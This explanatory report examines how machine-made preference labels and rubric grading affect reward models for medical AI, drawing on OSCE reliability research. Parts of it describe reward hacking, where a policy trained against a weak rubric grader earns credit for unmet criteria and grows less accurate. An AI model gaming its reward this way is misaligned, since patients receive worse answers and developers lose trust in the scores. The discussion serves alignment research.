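# Replacing clinicians' judgment with machine-made preference labels: what the reward model learns

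## How preference labels become a reward, and where a machine can replace the clinician

Developers of AI systems that answer medical questions usually train them in stages. A language model learns first from large amounts of text, then from examples of good answers, and then from judgments about which of two answers is better. Each recorded judgment is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these labels to score any answer. The developers then adjust the first model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does.

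In medicine, clinicians are best placed to judge. Many developers now get some or all of the judgments from a language model instead, because clinicians' time is expensive and they often disagree. Whether the reward model learns something worse depends on which clinician judgments are replaced and how "worse" is defined.

### One question, two answers

What should the next diagnostic step be for a healthy 50-year-old who has just had a first seizure and has normal blood tests? *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected questions like this one on a website where clinicians compare answers from two language models.

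Suppose answer A is short and recommends a brain scan and an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Answer B is longer and better laid out. It lists the common causes of seizures and recommends an EEG, but advises a scan only if the seizure recurs. A neurologist would most likely choose A, because a first seizure at 50 can be the first sign of a tumor or a stroke.

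The resulting label contains only the question, the two answers and a mark showing which one the neurologist preferred, not the reason for the choice. MedArena gave clinicians a box for their reasons, but they filled it in for only 153 of 1,571 preferences. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. So even a qualified clinician's label is not always a judgment about correctness.

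The reward model has to recover a scale of quality from thousands of such marks. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise contests into ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same question, and P is the probability that a labeler picks A. The function σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1, which is one half when the scores are equal. If r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 0.8, then σ(2.0 − 0.8) = σ(1.2) = 1 / (1 + 0.301) ≈ 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77 of 100 labelers would choose A.

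Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. At the scores above, the penalty is 0.26 if the neurologist chose A and 1.46 if the neurologist chose B, so an unexpected label changes the scores much more than an expected one. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey of the method's statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

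Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. From pairs alone, a reward model can therefore learn that A beats B but not that A is safe to act on. MedArena has a button for "neither", but a plain pair can't record that verdict. The size of the difference depends on how lopsided the choices are. If 77 of 100 clinicians choose A on pairs like this one, the fitted difference is about 1.2. If a machine judge biased toward long answers chose A only 40 times in 100, the difference would be −0.41, and the answer that puts off the scan would get the higher reward.

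In the last stage, the policy writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization shifts the policy toward answers that scored well. Developers subtract a penalty for drift, so the policy maximizes r − τ × KL. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons, a failure known as reward hacking. Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy on the original pairs gives only partial protection, because the trained policy comes to write answers that were rare or absent in the labeled data. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, fits the policy to the labels in one step, without a separate reward model. It uses the same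 Bradley–Terry formula, so it doesn't solve the problem of bad labels.

### Handing the label to a machine

RLAIF trains the reward model in the same way, but a language model replaces the human labeler. The reward model then fits the language model's probability of preferring A as closely as it would have fitted the human's.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe how to get a synthetic label, meaning one supplied by a language model. They gave the model a prompt containing instructions, the source text and both answers, and asked it to reason about the two. They then used the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. Because the order of the answers alone could change the label, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Their largest model, Google's PaLM 2 L, picked the same position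 both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. In a more direct variant, they dropped the reward model and had the language model score each answer from 1 to 10 during training.

Machine labels are attractive mainly because they save money and time. Lee and colleagues estimate that a machine label costs $0.06 and a human one $0.67, excluding the extra cost of experts. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical collection of about 100,000 questions with eight ranked answers each, which cost about $20,000 to build, mainly for calls to OpenAI's models. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a far smaller set of 7,034 pairs, for which physicians' time alone cost about $15,000. A fixed model with a fixed prompt also applies one standard, whereas a panel of physicians may apply several. However, the order of the answers can affect the model's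 labels, so this consistency takes some work to achieve.

One objection to machine-made labels is that a clinician may choose between A and B using knowledge that nobody has written into a prompt. Another is that machine judges have known biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for longer answers, for answers from similar models and for whichever answer comes first. Clinicians have biases too, but theirs will at least partly differ, while all the labels from one model share its faults. Lee and colleagues, whose own results favored RLAIF, still held that trained human experts should be the gold standard in medicine.

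### Four things a machine can supply

A machine can replace the clinician in labeling preferences, writing the answers, writing the rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) or grading answers against that rubric.

In nearly all of this work, models write the answers instead of clinicians, and this substitution gets little discussion. It limits what the reward model can learn, because if neither answer in a pair mentions the scan, no label on that pair can reward mentioning it.

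Rubrics need more explanation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical question and used the following reward, among others:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The weight of criterion j is wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. For the seizure question, suppose the scan is essential, the EEG is important and a list of causes is optional. Answer A includes the scan and the EEG, so it scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.0 = 0.85. Answer B includes the EEG and the causes, so it scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.50.

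Writing the rubric and grading against it can fail separately. If the grader ticks the scan criterion just because the word "scan" appears in B, B scores 1.0 and beats A even though the rubric is good. If the rubric's writer left out the scan criterion, A scores 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.70 and B scores 1.0, even with flawless grading.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found both failures in training runs. They trained a policy on medical questions with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its grading with that of three stronger models. Among the criteria the grader newly credited, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the run. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the better grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges working without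 it preferred the model from before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct and less concise. All of these judges were language models, so the experiment separates the two failures but does not show how clinicians would have ranked the answers.

Medical datasets described as "expert" or "physician-verified" can use almost any mixture of the four. For example, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a widely used test of medical answers, but a single model does the grading.

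| Project | Answers | Preference label | Rubric | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedArena, Wu and colleagues | Models | Clinicians | None | None |
| UltraMedical, Zhang and colleagues | Models | GPT-4 | None | None |
| Rubrics as Rewards, Gunjal and colleagues | The policy in training | None | GPT-4o, from reference answers | GPT-4o-mini |
| ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues | Models | Physicians | GPT-5.1 drafts, physicians revise | Qwen3-32B |
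| HealthBench | Models under test | None | Physicians | GPT-4.1 |

The table makes some of these projects look better than they are. In UltraMedical, people corrected only about 900 pairs, all for a test set, and they included graduate students and researchers as well as clinicians. When several answers tied for first place, the rule was to favor the one from GPT-4, which was also the labeler.

ClinAlign involves much more physician work, but it still uses a machine at every stage. GPT-5.1 picked the medical questions from a pool of 103,575. Three physicians labeled each pair, GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric to fit their majority choice, one physician revised it and another audited the revision. Lyu and colleagues chose the open model Qwen3-32B to do the grading during training because it matched GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of rubric judgments, so the choice rested on agreement with another machine. GPT-4.1's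 own agreement with physicians is decent but well short of complete. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared it with 6,200 physician grades from HealthBench and obtained a macro-F1 of 0.71, where 1 would mean that every "met" and "not met" matched the physicians' grades.

A single reward model can also learn from a mixture. The one in the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) learned from pairs that a scoring model selected and pairs that people annotated.

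Machines do the grading because no panel of clinicians could keep up with the volume. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question during training, so one pass over their 20,000 medical questions yields 320,000 answers to grade. The realistic alternative to a machine grader is a reward model trained on clinicians' labels, which is also a machine. A trial that replaces physicians' labels with GPT-4's therefore tests something different from a trial that replaces physicians' rubrics with GPT-4's, and a good result in one does not imply a good result in the other.

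### Measuring agreement

The case for a machine judge usually rests on a figure for its agreement with clinicians. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to overrate, because two raters who toss coins over pairs of answers will agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates Pₑ by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each category and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If a judge and a clinician each pick the first-listed answer half of the time and agree on 80% of pairs, κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.

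Correcting for chance matters most when a verdict is rare. If two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers as dangerous, their expected agreement by chance is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 86 answers, they have flagged only 3 answers in common, and kappa is only 0.04 / 0.18 ≈ 0.22.

On a common scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify breaks of the upper arm near the shoulder, uses this scale but notes that its bands are arbitrary. The physicians in ClinAlign had a kappa of 0.47, which is moderate on this scale, and all three made the same choice on 55.2% of pairs. A machine judge with a kappa of 0.47 against such physicians would agree with them about as well as they agree with one another. It could still do more harm than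 another physician, because kappa does not show whether the disagreements are scattered at random or follow a pattern, such as always favoring the longer answer.

### Three meanings of "erode"

Whether synthetic labels erode the reward is really three questions, each with its own test.

To test whether the reward model agrees less with clinicians it has not learned from, researchers set aside some pairs, have new clinicians label them, and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the clinicians' choice. The machine judge must not contribute to these labels, because the test would then show only how well the reward model had learned to reproduce the machine judge's preferences.

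In a blind comparison, clinicians would judge answers from a policy trained on expert labels against answers from one trained on synthetic labels, to see whether they rate the second policy lower. This test comes closer to what matters than measuring the reward model's accuracy, because patients interact only with the policy. A less accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a worse policy. In trials by Lee and colleagues on summaries and general dialogue, reward models trained on machine labels matched human choices less often than those trained on human labels, but human raters found the resulting policies at least as good.

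Average accuracy can hide a higher failure rate on rare or dangerous cases. If 2 questions in 100 concern an emergency and the policy mishandles half of them, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Most people who have a first seizure and follow answer B might come to no harm, but the few with a tumor would lose time they needed. A test has to deliberately include enough of these cases to measure how often the policy fails on them.

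All three tests take the clinician's verdict as the standard, so none can be more precise than clinicians' agreement with each other allows.

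## How reliable clinicians' ratings are: evidence from OSCEs and from grading AI answers

Medical educators have spent decades measuring how much clinicians' ratings depend on which clinician gives them, because schools and licensing bodies use those ratings to decide who may practice. Their methods also work for physicians' grades of AI answers.

### How an OSCE works

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates pass through timed stations. At each, they perform a task, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient with chest pain, and an examiner scores them with a checklist, an overall rating or both. Ronald Harden introduced the format in 1975 as an alternative to the "long case", in which a candidate examined one patient at length.

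An OSCE has many stations because a candidate's score at one is a poor guide to how they would do at another. Educators call this case specificity. A candidate who handles chest pain well, for example, may handle back pain badly.

To find out how much of a score reflects the candidate, researchers use generalizability theory, a statistical method developed by Lee Cronbach. It divides the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, among its sources. If every examiner scores every candidate at every station, there are seven:

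σ²(total) = σ²(c) + σ²(s) + σ²(e) + σ²(cs) + σ²(ce) + σ²(se) + σ²(cse)

The letters c, s and e stand for candidate, station and examiner, so the first three terms measure variation in candidates' ability, stations' difficulty and examiners' strictness. The terms with two letters are interactions, and σ²(cs) is case specificity. An examiner who favors particular candidates adds to σ²(ce), and one who is strict only at the suturing station adds to σ²(se). The last term, the residual, contains everything else, including chance.

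Reliability is the share of the variance in final marks that comes from real differences between candidates. If all candidates meet the same stations and examiners, difficulty and strictness shift everyone's mark equally and don't affect the ranking. The reliability of the ranking, called the generalizability coefficient, is then

G = σ²(c) / [σ²(c) + σ²(cs)/nₛ + σ²(ce)/nₑ + σ²(cse)/(nₛnₑ)]

where nₛ is the number of stations and nₑ the number of examiners who score each performance. A value of 1 means that a repeat of the examination would rank the candidates identically.

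If the pass mark is fixed in advance, or candidates meet different examiners, the difficulty of the exam and the strictness of the examiners also count as error. *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors* (Möltner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that a four-station exam of 300 students in Heidelberg had a reliability of 0.65 for ranking the students and 0.53 for their absolute marks.

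### More stations or more examiners

Few studies can estimate all seven components, because few have every examiner score everything. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, managed it by filming 12 veterinary students at four stations and showing all the videos to 12 raters. For checklist scores from the six raters who were new to OSCEs, σ²(c) was 17.79, σ²(cs) was 83.16, σ²(ce) was 0 and σ²(cse) was 99.65. With four stations and one rater, therefore:

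G = 17.79 / (17.79 + 83.16/4 + 0 + 99.65/4) = 17.79 / 63.49 ≈ 0.28

Adding a second rater raises this to 0.35, while adding four stations and keeping one rater raises it to 0.44. Both changes double the number of scores, but the second rater watches the same four performances and so doesn't reduce the error from case specificity, which is large here.

In the six experienced raters' scores, by contrast, case specificity was smaller and σ²(ce) was no longer zero, so adding a second rater gave about the same reliability as adding four stations (0.64 against 0.63). This calculation assumes that the same rater sits at every station, but in an ordinary OSCE each station has its own examiner, so adding a station also adds an examiner. Read and colleagues did not work out that case, but their variance components give 0.67 for four stations with two examiners each and 0.72 for eight stations with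 one each. All of these figures are probably somewhat high, because half of the students had 120 hours of clinical skills training and the other half had 15, which exaggerates the differences in ability.

Adding stations has an even larger advantage over adding examiners when examiners agree closely. *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview* describes a medical school interview in which two judges scored 29 participants at three stations. The interaction of participant and station accounted for 51% of the variance, and differences between the judges accounted for 0.2%. The reliability was 0.70. By the formula above, dropping one judge would lower it by about 0.01, while doubling the stations with a single judge would raise it to about 0.81.

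### What large examinations have found

Most schools can afford only one examiner per station, which makes it hard to isolate the examiner's effect on the score. *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) studied 278 medical students in Mexico City who took one of four versions of an 18-station examination at six sites. The analysis had to treat station, examiner and actor as a single source of variance. Students accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in station scores and stations for 11.4%. Differences in station difficulty between sites and versions accounted for another third, and 51% was residual, which here includes case specificity.

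Trejo-Mejía and colleagues report a reliability of 0.93, which is hard to reconcile with these components. The usual formula gives 17.65 / (17.65 + 187.37/18) ≈ 0.63. The final marks also point to a reliability below 0.93. Their standard deviation was 5.7, so their variance was about 32, and the student component of 17.65 is only a little more than half of that.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, analyzed the results of 439 students in South Korea who each faced eight cases. They analyzed single checklist items, about 20 per case, so differences between students accounted for only 1% to 1.5% of the variance. Reliability was still 0.69 to 0.71 on each of the four days, because each student's result averages about 160 items. Each case had one examiner, and the analysis did not include examiners.

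Item difficulty accounted for more than half of the variance, but this doesn't support Park and colleagues' conclusion that adding items would improve reliability more than adding cases. A hard item is hard for everyone, so its difficulty is not part of the reliability formula for ranking. On the first day's figures, 200 items would give a reliability of 0.75 if spread over ten cases and 0.73 if spread over eight. Adding items may still be more economical, since each new case needs more examiners and actors.

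OSCE scores typically have a reliability of about 0.65 to 0.70. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) pooled 188 values of Cronbach's alpha from 39 studies and obtained 0.66 across stations. Alpha equals the generalizability coefficient, G, when each station yields one score. Examinations with more stations or more examiners per station were more reliable than average. For physiotherapy examinations, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of measurement properties* reports a pooled alpha of 0.55.

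A newer meta-analysis by Peng, Luo and colleagues, *Impact of station number and duration time per station*, found the highest alpha, 0.88, in examinations with 5 to 10 short stations. This seems to contradict the advice to add stations, but the meta-analysis compares different examinations, with different candidates and tasks, and does not show that any one of them would become more reliable with fewer stations.

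An exam can also be unreliable when its examiners agree. *Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination* follows a nuclear medicine residency exam from 2019 to 2024. Paired examiners scored consistently with each other in 22 of 30 comparisons, yet alpha ranged from 0.76 in 2020 to 0.05 in 2023. Two examiners can agree on how a resident did at one station even if that performance barely predicts how the resident will do at the next.

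### Hawks and doves

Examiners call their strict colleagues hawks and their lenient ones doves. To measure strictness, researchers have to separate it from the luck of seeing weak candidates. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, used a British examination for physicians in which two examiners watch each encounter and mark it independently. If A marks lower than B, and B lower than C, the three can be placed on one scale even if A and C never meet. The mathematics is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model that turns preference labels into a reward. In simplified form:

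log-odds of the higher mark = candidate's ability − station's difficulty − height of the mark − examiner's strictness

In 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners, candidates accounted for 87% of the systematic variance, which excludes interactions and chance, while examiners accounted for 12% and stations for 1%. Most examiners fell in the middle of the range of strictness, so hawks (strict examiners) and doves (lenient ones) are the ends of a scale rather than two types of people. Correcting for strictness would have changed the result for 4.1% of candidates. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* points out that the effect was small partly because ten examiners assessed each candidate.

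Examiners had much larger effects on scores in other examinations. In *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, Homer (2022) analyzed 313,593 station scores from PLAB2, an 18-station test for foreign-trained doctors who want to work in Britain. Examiners accounted for 15.9% of the variance and candidates for 11.4%, while 66.5% was residual. An earlier study of communication skills, summarized in *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, attributed 44% of the variance to examiners' strictness and 10.3% to students' ability.

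In *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination*, Spanke, Raus and colleagues (2019) found that students' grades depended more on the rater than on the case. To stop students from passing on details of the cases, they kept the complaint at each of five stations the same but varied the underlying disease. They worried that some students would draw harder diseases. Among 169 students, the scenario accounted for 4% to 9% of the variance in a station's grades, and the rater for 20% to 50%. The strictest and most lenient raters differed by more than one grade on a five-grade scale. The raters were general practitioners with 15 to 30 minutes of preparation, and only one scored each performance.

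Students whose patient had a dangerous heart condition got grades 0.4 worse on average than students whose patient had acid reflux, although the checklist was the same. Spanke and colleagues suspect that raters marked the same mistake down more when it could have killed the patient.

Averaging over stations removes many of the wrong pass/fail decisions caused by examiner effects. *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs* (Homer, 2023) reports that these effects in PLAB2 wrongly passed about 5% of candidates and wrongly failed about another 5% at a single station, compared with 0.4% and 3.3% over the whole examination.

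Differences in examiners' strictness can also be corrected. When examiners at different sites see different candidates, a low average could mean strict examiners or weak candidates. Video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA) gives examiners some of the same performances to score. In the version described in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, staff film a few candidates at every station, and examiners score four of these videos as well as their live candidates. A statistical model then uses the shared videos to estimate how strict each group of examiners is and to adjust the marks.

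Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, applied the method across the sites of a 16-station examination. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, simulated examinations to see how the accuracy of the adjusted scores depends on the number of videos, the share of examiners who take part and the size of the original differences between examiners.

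This kind of adjustment helps with an examiner who is consistently strict, but it can't resolve disagreement about a particular performance, which is the main problem for preference labels. A strict physician who would give both answers low marks still has to pick one, so general strictness cancels out in a comparison. Strictness does affect the result when a physician scores a single answer or decides whether it meets a criterion.

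### Physicians grading AI answers in HealthBench

HealthBench, the test of medical answers with physician-written rubrics, also has a large set of physicians' grades. Each grade records whether one physician thought an answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these grades, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an answer and one of 34 criteria. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and they disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the cases.

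In a model in the style of generalizability theory, the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in grades, the criterion for 15.8% and the residual for 81.8%. Differences in strictness between physicians therefore matter much less here than in PLAB2, perhaps because a yes-or-no question leaves less room for them than a 12-point scale. Removing the grades of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, and an adjustment like VESCA would bring almost no improvement.

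Disagreement was also hard to predict. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a clear difference in how often physicians disagreed. A model that used the length of the answer, the wording of the criterion and similar features ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Specialty and these features would therefore be of little help in choosing which cases to send to a second physician.

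One feature did matter. A separate group of physicians had labeled some of the questions according to the kind of uncertainty in them:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while true medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can still agree that a good answer should say so. But if the question about a first seizure gave no age, a physician who pictured a 20-year-old might accept the answer that delays the brain scan, while one who pictured a 60-year-old would not.

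The categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians may disagree more on questions with missing context because the criteria for those questions are harder to grade. Criteria about whether the answer asks for more information, for example, had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30%. Still, adding the patient's age to a question costs little compared with hiring another physician.

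### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas go too far in treating the 81.8% residual as noise, which they attribute to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and being inconsistent from one occasion to the next. Their model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another does not, and every physician grades both correctly, the difference between "met" and "not met" still ends up in the residual, so the residual could be very large even if physicians agreed perfectly.

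PLAB2 has only one examiner per performance, so nobody can separate these parts. HealthBench has at least two graders per case, which allows a rough separation. The following estimate is this report's calculation from the published totals, not a result of Borgohain and Mariathas.

Let q be the share of physicians who would mark a given case as met. Two physicians picked at random disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). Averaged over all cases, this probability is 0.22, so the variance that comes from disagreement within cases is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance of a yes-or-no grade with a 77% pass rate is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. What remains comes from differences between cases on which physicians tend to agree:

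reliability of one grade = (0.177 − 0.11) / 0.177 ≈ 0.38

About 38% of the variance is therefore shared judgment and 62% is disagreement. Of those 38 points, 16 come from the criterion, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The other 22 are differences between cases under the same criterion that clinicians agree on. The published model leaves these 22 points in the residual, so roughly a quarter of the residual is shared judgment.

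This correction helps less than it might seem to, because a reward model has to tell good answers from bad ones, and physicians' agreement that one criterion is harder than another doesn't help with that. Among cases graded on the same criterion, the reliability of one grade falls to about 22 / 84 ≈ 0.26.

The calculation also can't show why physicians disagree. No physician graded the same case twice, so a lasting difference of opinion looks the same as a lapse of attention. Lapses could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had earlier classed as atypical and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

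### The gain from averaging physicians

If R is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

R(k) = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

For HealthBench, averaging three physicians' ratings gives a reliability of 3 × 0.38 / (1 + 2 × 0.38) ≈ 0.65. The gain from each additional physician shrinks quickly, with five giving about 0.75 and ten only 0.86.

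A single label is more reliable in other grading tasks than in HealthBench. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers to 200 questions were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.61. ClinAlign's physicians had a kappa of 0.47, which is between the HealthBench figure and the German one. Kappa can be used as the reliability of one label because the HealthBench calculation also measures agreement corrected for chance.

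| What physicians judged | One physician | Average of three | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer meets a criterion (HealthBench) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Which of two answers is better (ClinAlign) | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Whether an answer is correct (German questions) | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The author calculated the columns for three and five physicians by assuming that the extra physicians resemble the first ones and judge independently. The rows may differ because of the questions and the physicians as well as the kind of judgment, but physicians plausibly agree more about correctness than about overall quality.

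More detailed instructions don't always make examiners agree more. Schmitt, Möltner and colleagues (2016), in *Study on the Interrater Reliability of an OSPE (Objective Structured Practical Examination)*, compared two semesters of a dental examination in which every examiner graded every student. In the second semester, examiners also had a detailed manual that defined each grade. The correlation between the two examiners who took part in both semesters fell from 0.64 to 0.33. The students were different too, so the manual may not be the whole cause of the drop, but it clearly didn't produce agreement.

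### What a single expert label can carry

Adding stations to an OSCE improves reliability more than adding examiners does, but this finding does not carry over directly to grading AI answers. An OSCE measures a candidate's general ability, so an unusual weakness on one case is error. A preference label compares two answers to one question and should capture how good they are in that particular case, so the verdict becomes more reliable only if more physicians judge the same pair.

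How much additional votes help depends on how divided physicians are. If 80% of physicians would prefer answer A, a single label matches the majority 80% of the time, a majority vote of three does so 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five 94%. If only 60% would prefer A, the figures are 60%, 65% and 68%. In such a case, a majority verdict also hides how close the choice was, which is needed to set the size of the difference in reward. Keeping the individual votes preserves this information.

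Single labels also make it harder to test a reward model or an LLM judge. With the level of disagreement in HealthBench, a grader that always gave the physicians' majority verdict would still contradict between 11% and 22% of individual grades, and the test would count all of those as errors.

Averaging ratings from more physicians does not remove a mistake they all share. If most of them follow outdated advice about seizures, adding physicians makes the average rating reflect that advice more consistently.

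Each verdict in a test set has to be reliable on its own, so it is worth paying three to five physicians per case. Training is closer to an OSCE, because the reward model learns general patterns from thousands of cases. With a fixed budget, it may learn more from one label on each of 3,000 pairs than from three labels on each of 1,000, as long as the physicians' errors are random and not biased in the same direction.

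## What experts know but cannot write down: checklists, global ratings and tacit judgment

The clinicians who used MedArena gave a reason for only about one in ten of their choices. Many were probably in a hurry, but some may have had a preference they could not fully explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought this was common among skilled people. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), giving the example of cyclists who cannot say how they keep their balance. The essay *Tacit knowledge* (2009) retells his example of a trainee physician who at first sees only patches of light and dark in an X-ray but, after enough practice, sees a lung with a tumor.

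A doctor who senses that a child is seriously ill before naming any specific sign may be using tacit knowledge. This matters for training AI systems because a clinician can pick the better of two answers without explaining why, while someone writing a rubric has to spell out what makes an answer better.

### Unstated, or impossible to state

Some expert knowledge is missing from a rubric only because nobody asked for it. A neurologist who prefers the answer that recommends a brain scan after a first seizure could easily add the criterion "recommends a scan". Other knowledge may be hard to put into words. The same neurologist may feel that an answer sounds too calm for the situation without being able to say what wording would have been right.

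How deep this resistance goes is disputed. According to Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Collins, who classified types of tacit knowledge, holds that the physics of cycling can be explained completely but that people can't calculate fast enough to use it. Cheng thinks the obstacle is one of principle. When a skilled cook carves an ox, the best angle of the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, and so on. Cheng argues that no set of if-then rules can capture variables that depend on one another in this way.

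That conclusion goes too far. Engineers describe such variables with equations, and a language model is itself a finite written list of numbers and arithmetic steps, even though nobody can read it. Cheng's main evidence is the failure of the expert systems of the 1980s, programs built by interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules. That failure supports a more modest claim, which is enough for the argument about rubrics, that asking experts for their rules leaves out much of what they can do.

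Research on gut feeling gives some idea of how much experts leave out when they write down what they know. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* describes a study in which 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections and recorded whether they felt that something was wrong. They had this feeling more often when the child had low energy, shortness of breath, pallor, wheezing or fast breathing, all of which could go on a checklist. Once the researchers allowed for such factors, the feeling did not predict whether the child would return with a worsening illness.

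Other studies leave more room for tacit judgment. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* describes a study in which gut feeling pointed to serious illness even when the clinical assessment had not. Acting on it might have caught two of six missed cases but caused 44 false alarms. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a feeling that the child was seriously ill had little predictive value, especially among residents (doctors still in specialist training), although a feeling of reassurance predicted that the child had no serious bacterial infection. Gut feeling may therefore contain information that the written assessment lacks, but researchers can trace much of it to signs they can name, and the rest is a weak signal.

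### Checklists against global ratings

OSCEs allow a more direct test, because examiners can score the same performance in two ways. A checklist works like a rubric and contains only the actions its author listed. For a global rating, the examiner judges the whole performance, or broad aspects such as efficiency, and can use anything they noticed. If experts know more than they can list, their global ratings should distinguish good candidates from poor ones better than checklists do.

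Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested this with 53 surgical residents, who had one to six years of training and performed simulated operations at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then a global rating, and another gave only a global rating. Consistency across stations, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for the global ratings given alone.

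The global ratings also tracked experience better. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. The pattern was similar when Regehr and colleagues used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations. This second comparison matters because more consistent scores are not necessarily more accurate, as when an examiner always favors confident candidates.

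Later research has been more favorable to checklists. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) combined 45 studies of 1,819 trainees in simulated procedures. Global ratings were more consistent across stations, but two raters agreed slightly better when they used a checklist. In most studies, both methods separated trainees by level about equally well, and where they differed, the global rating usually did better.

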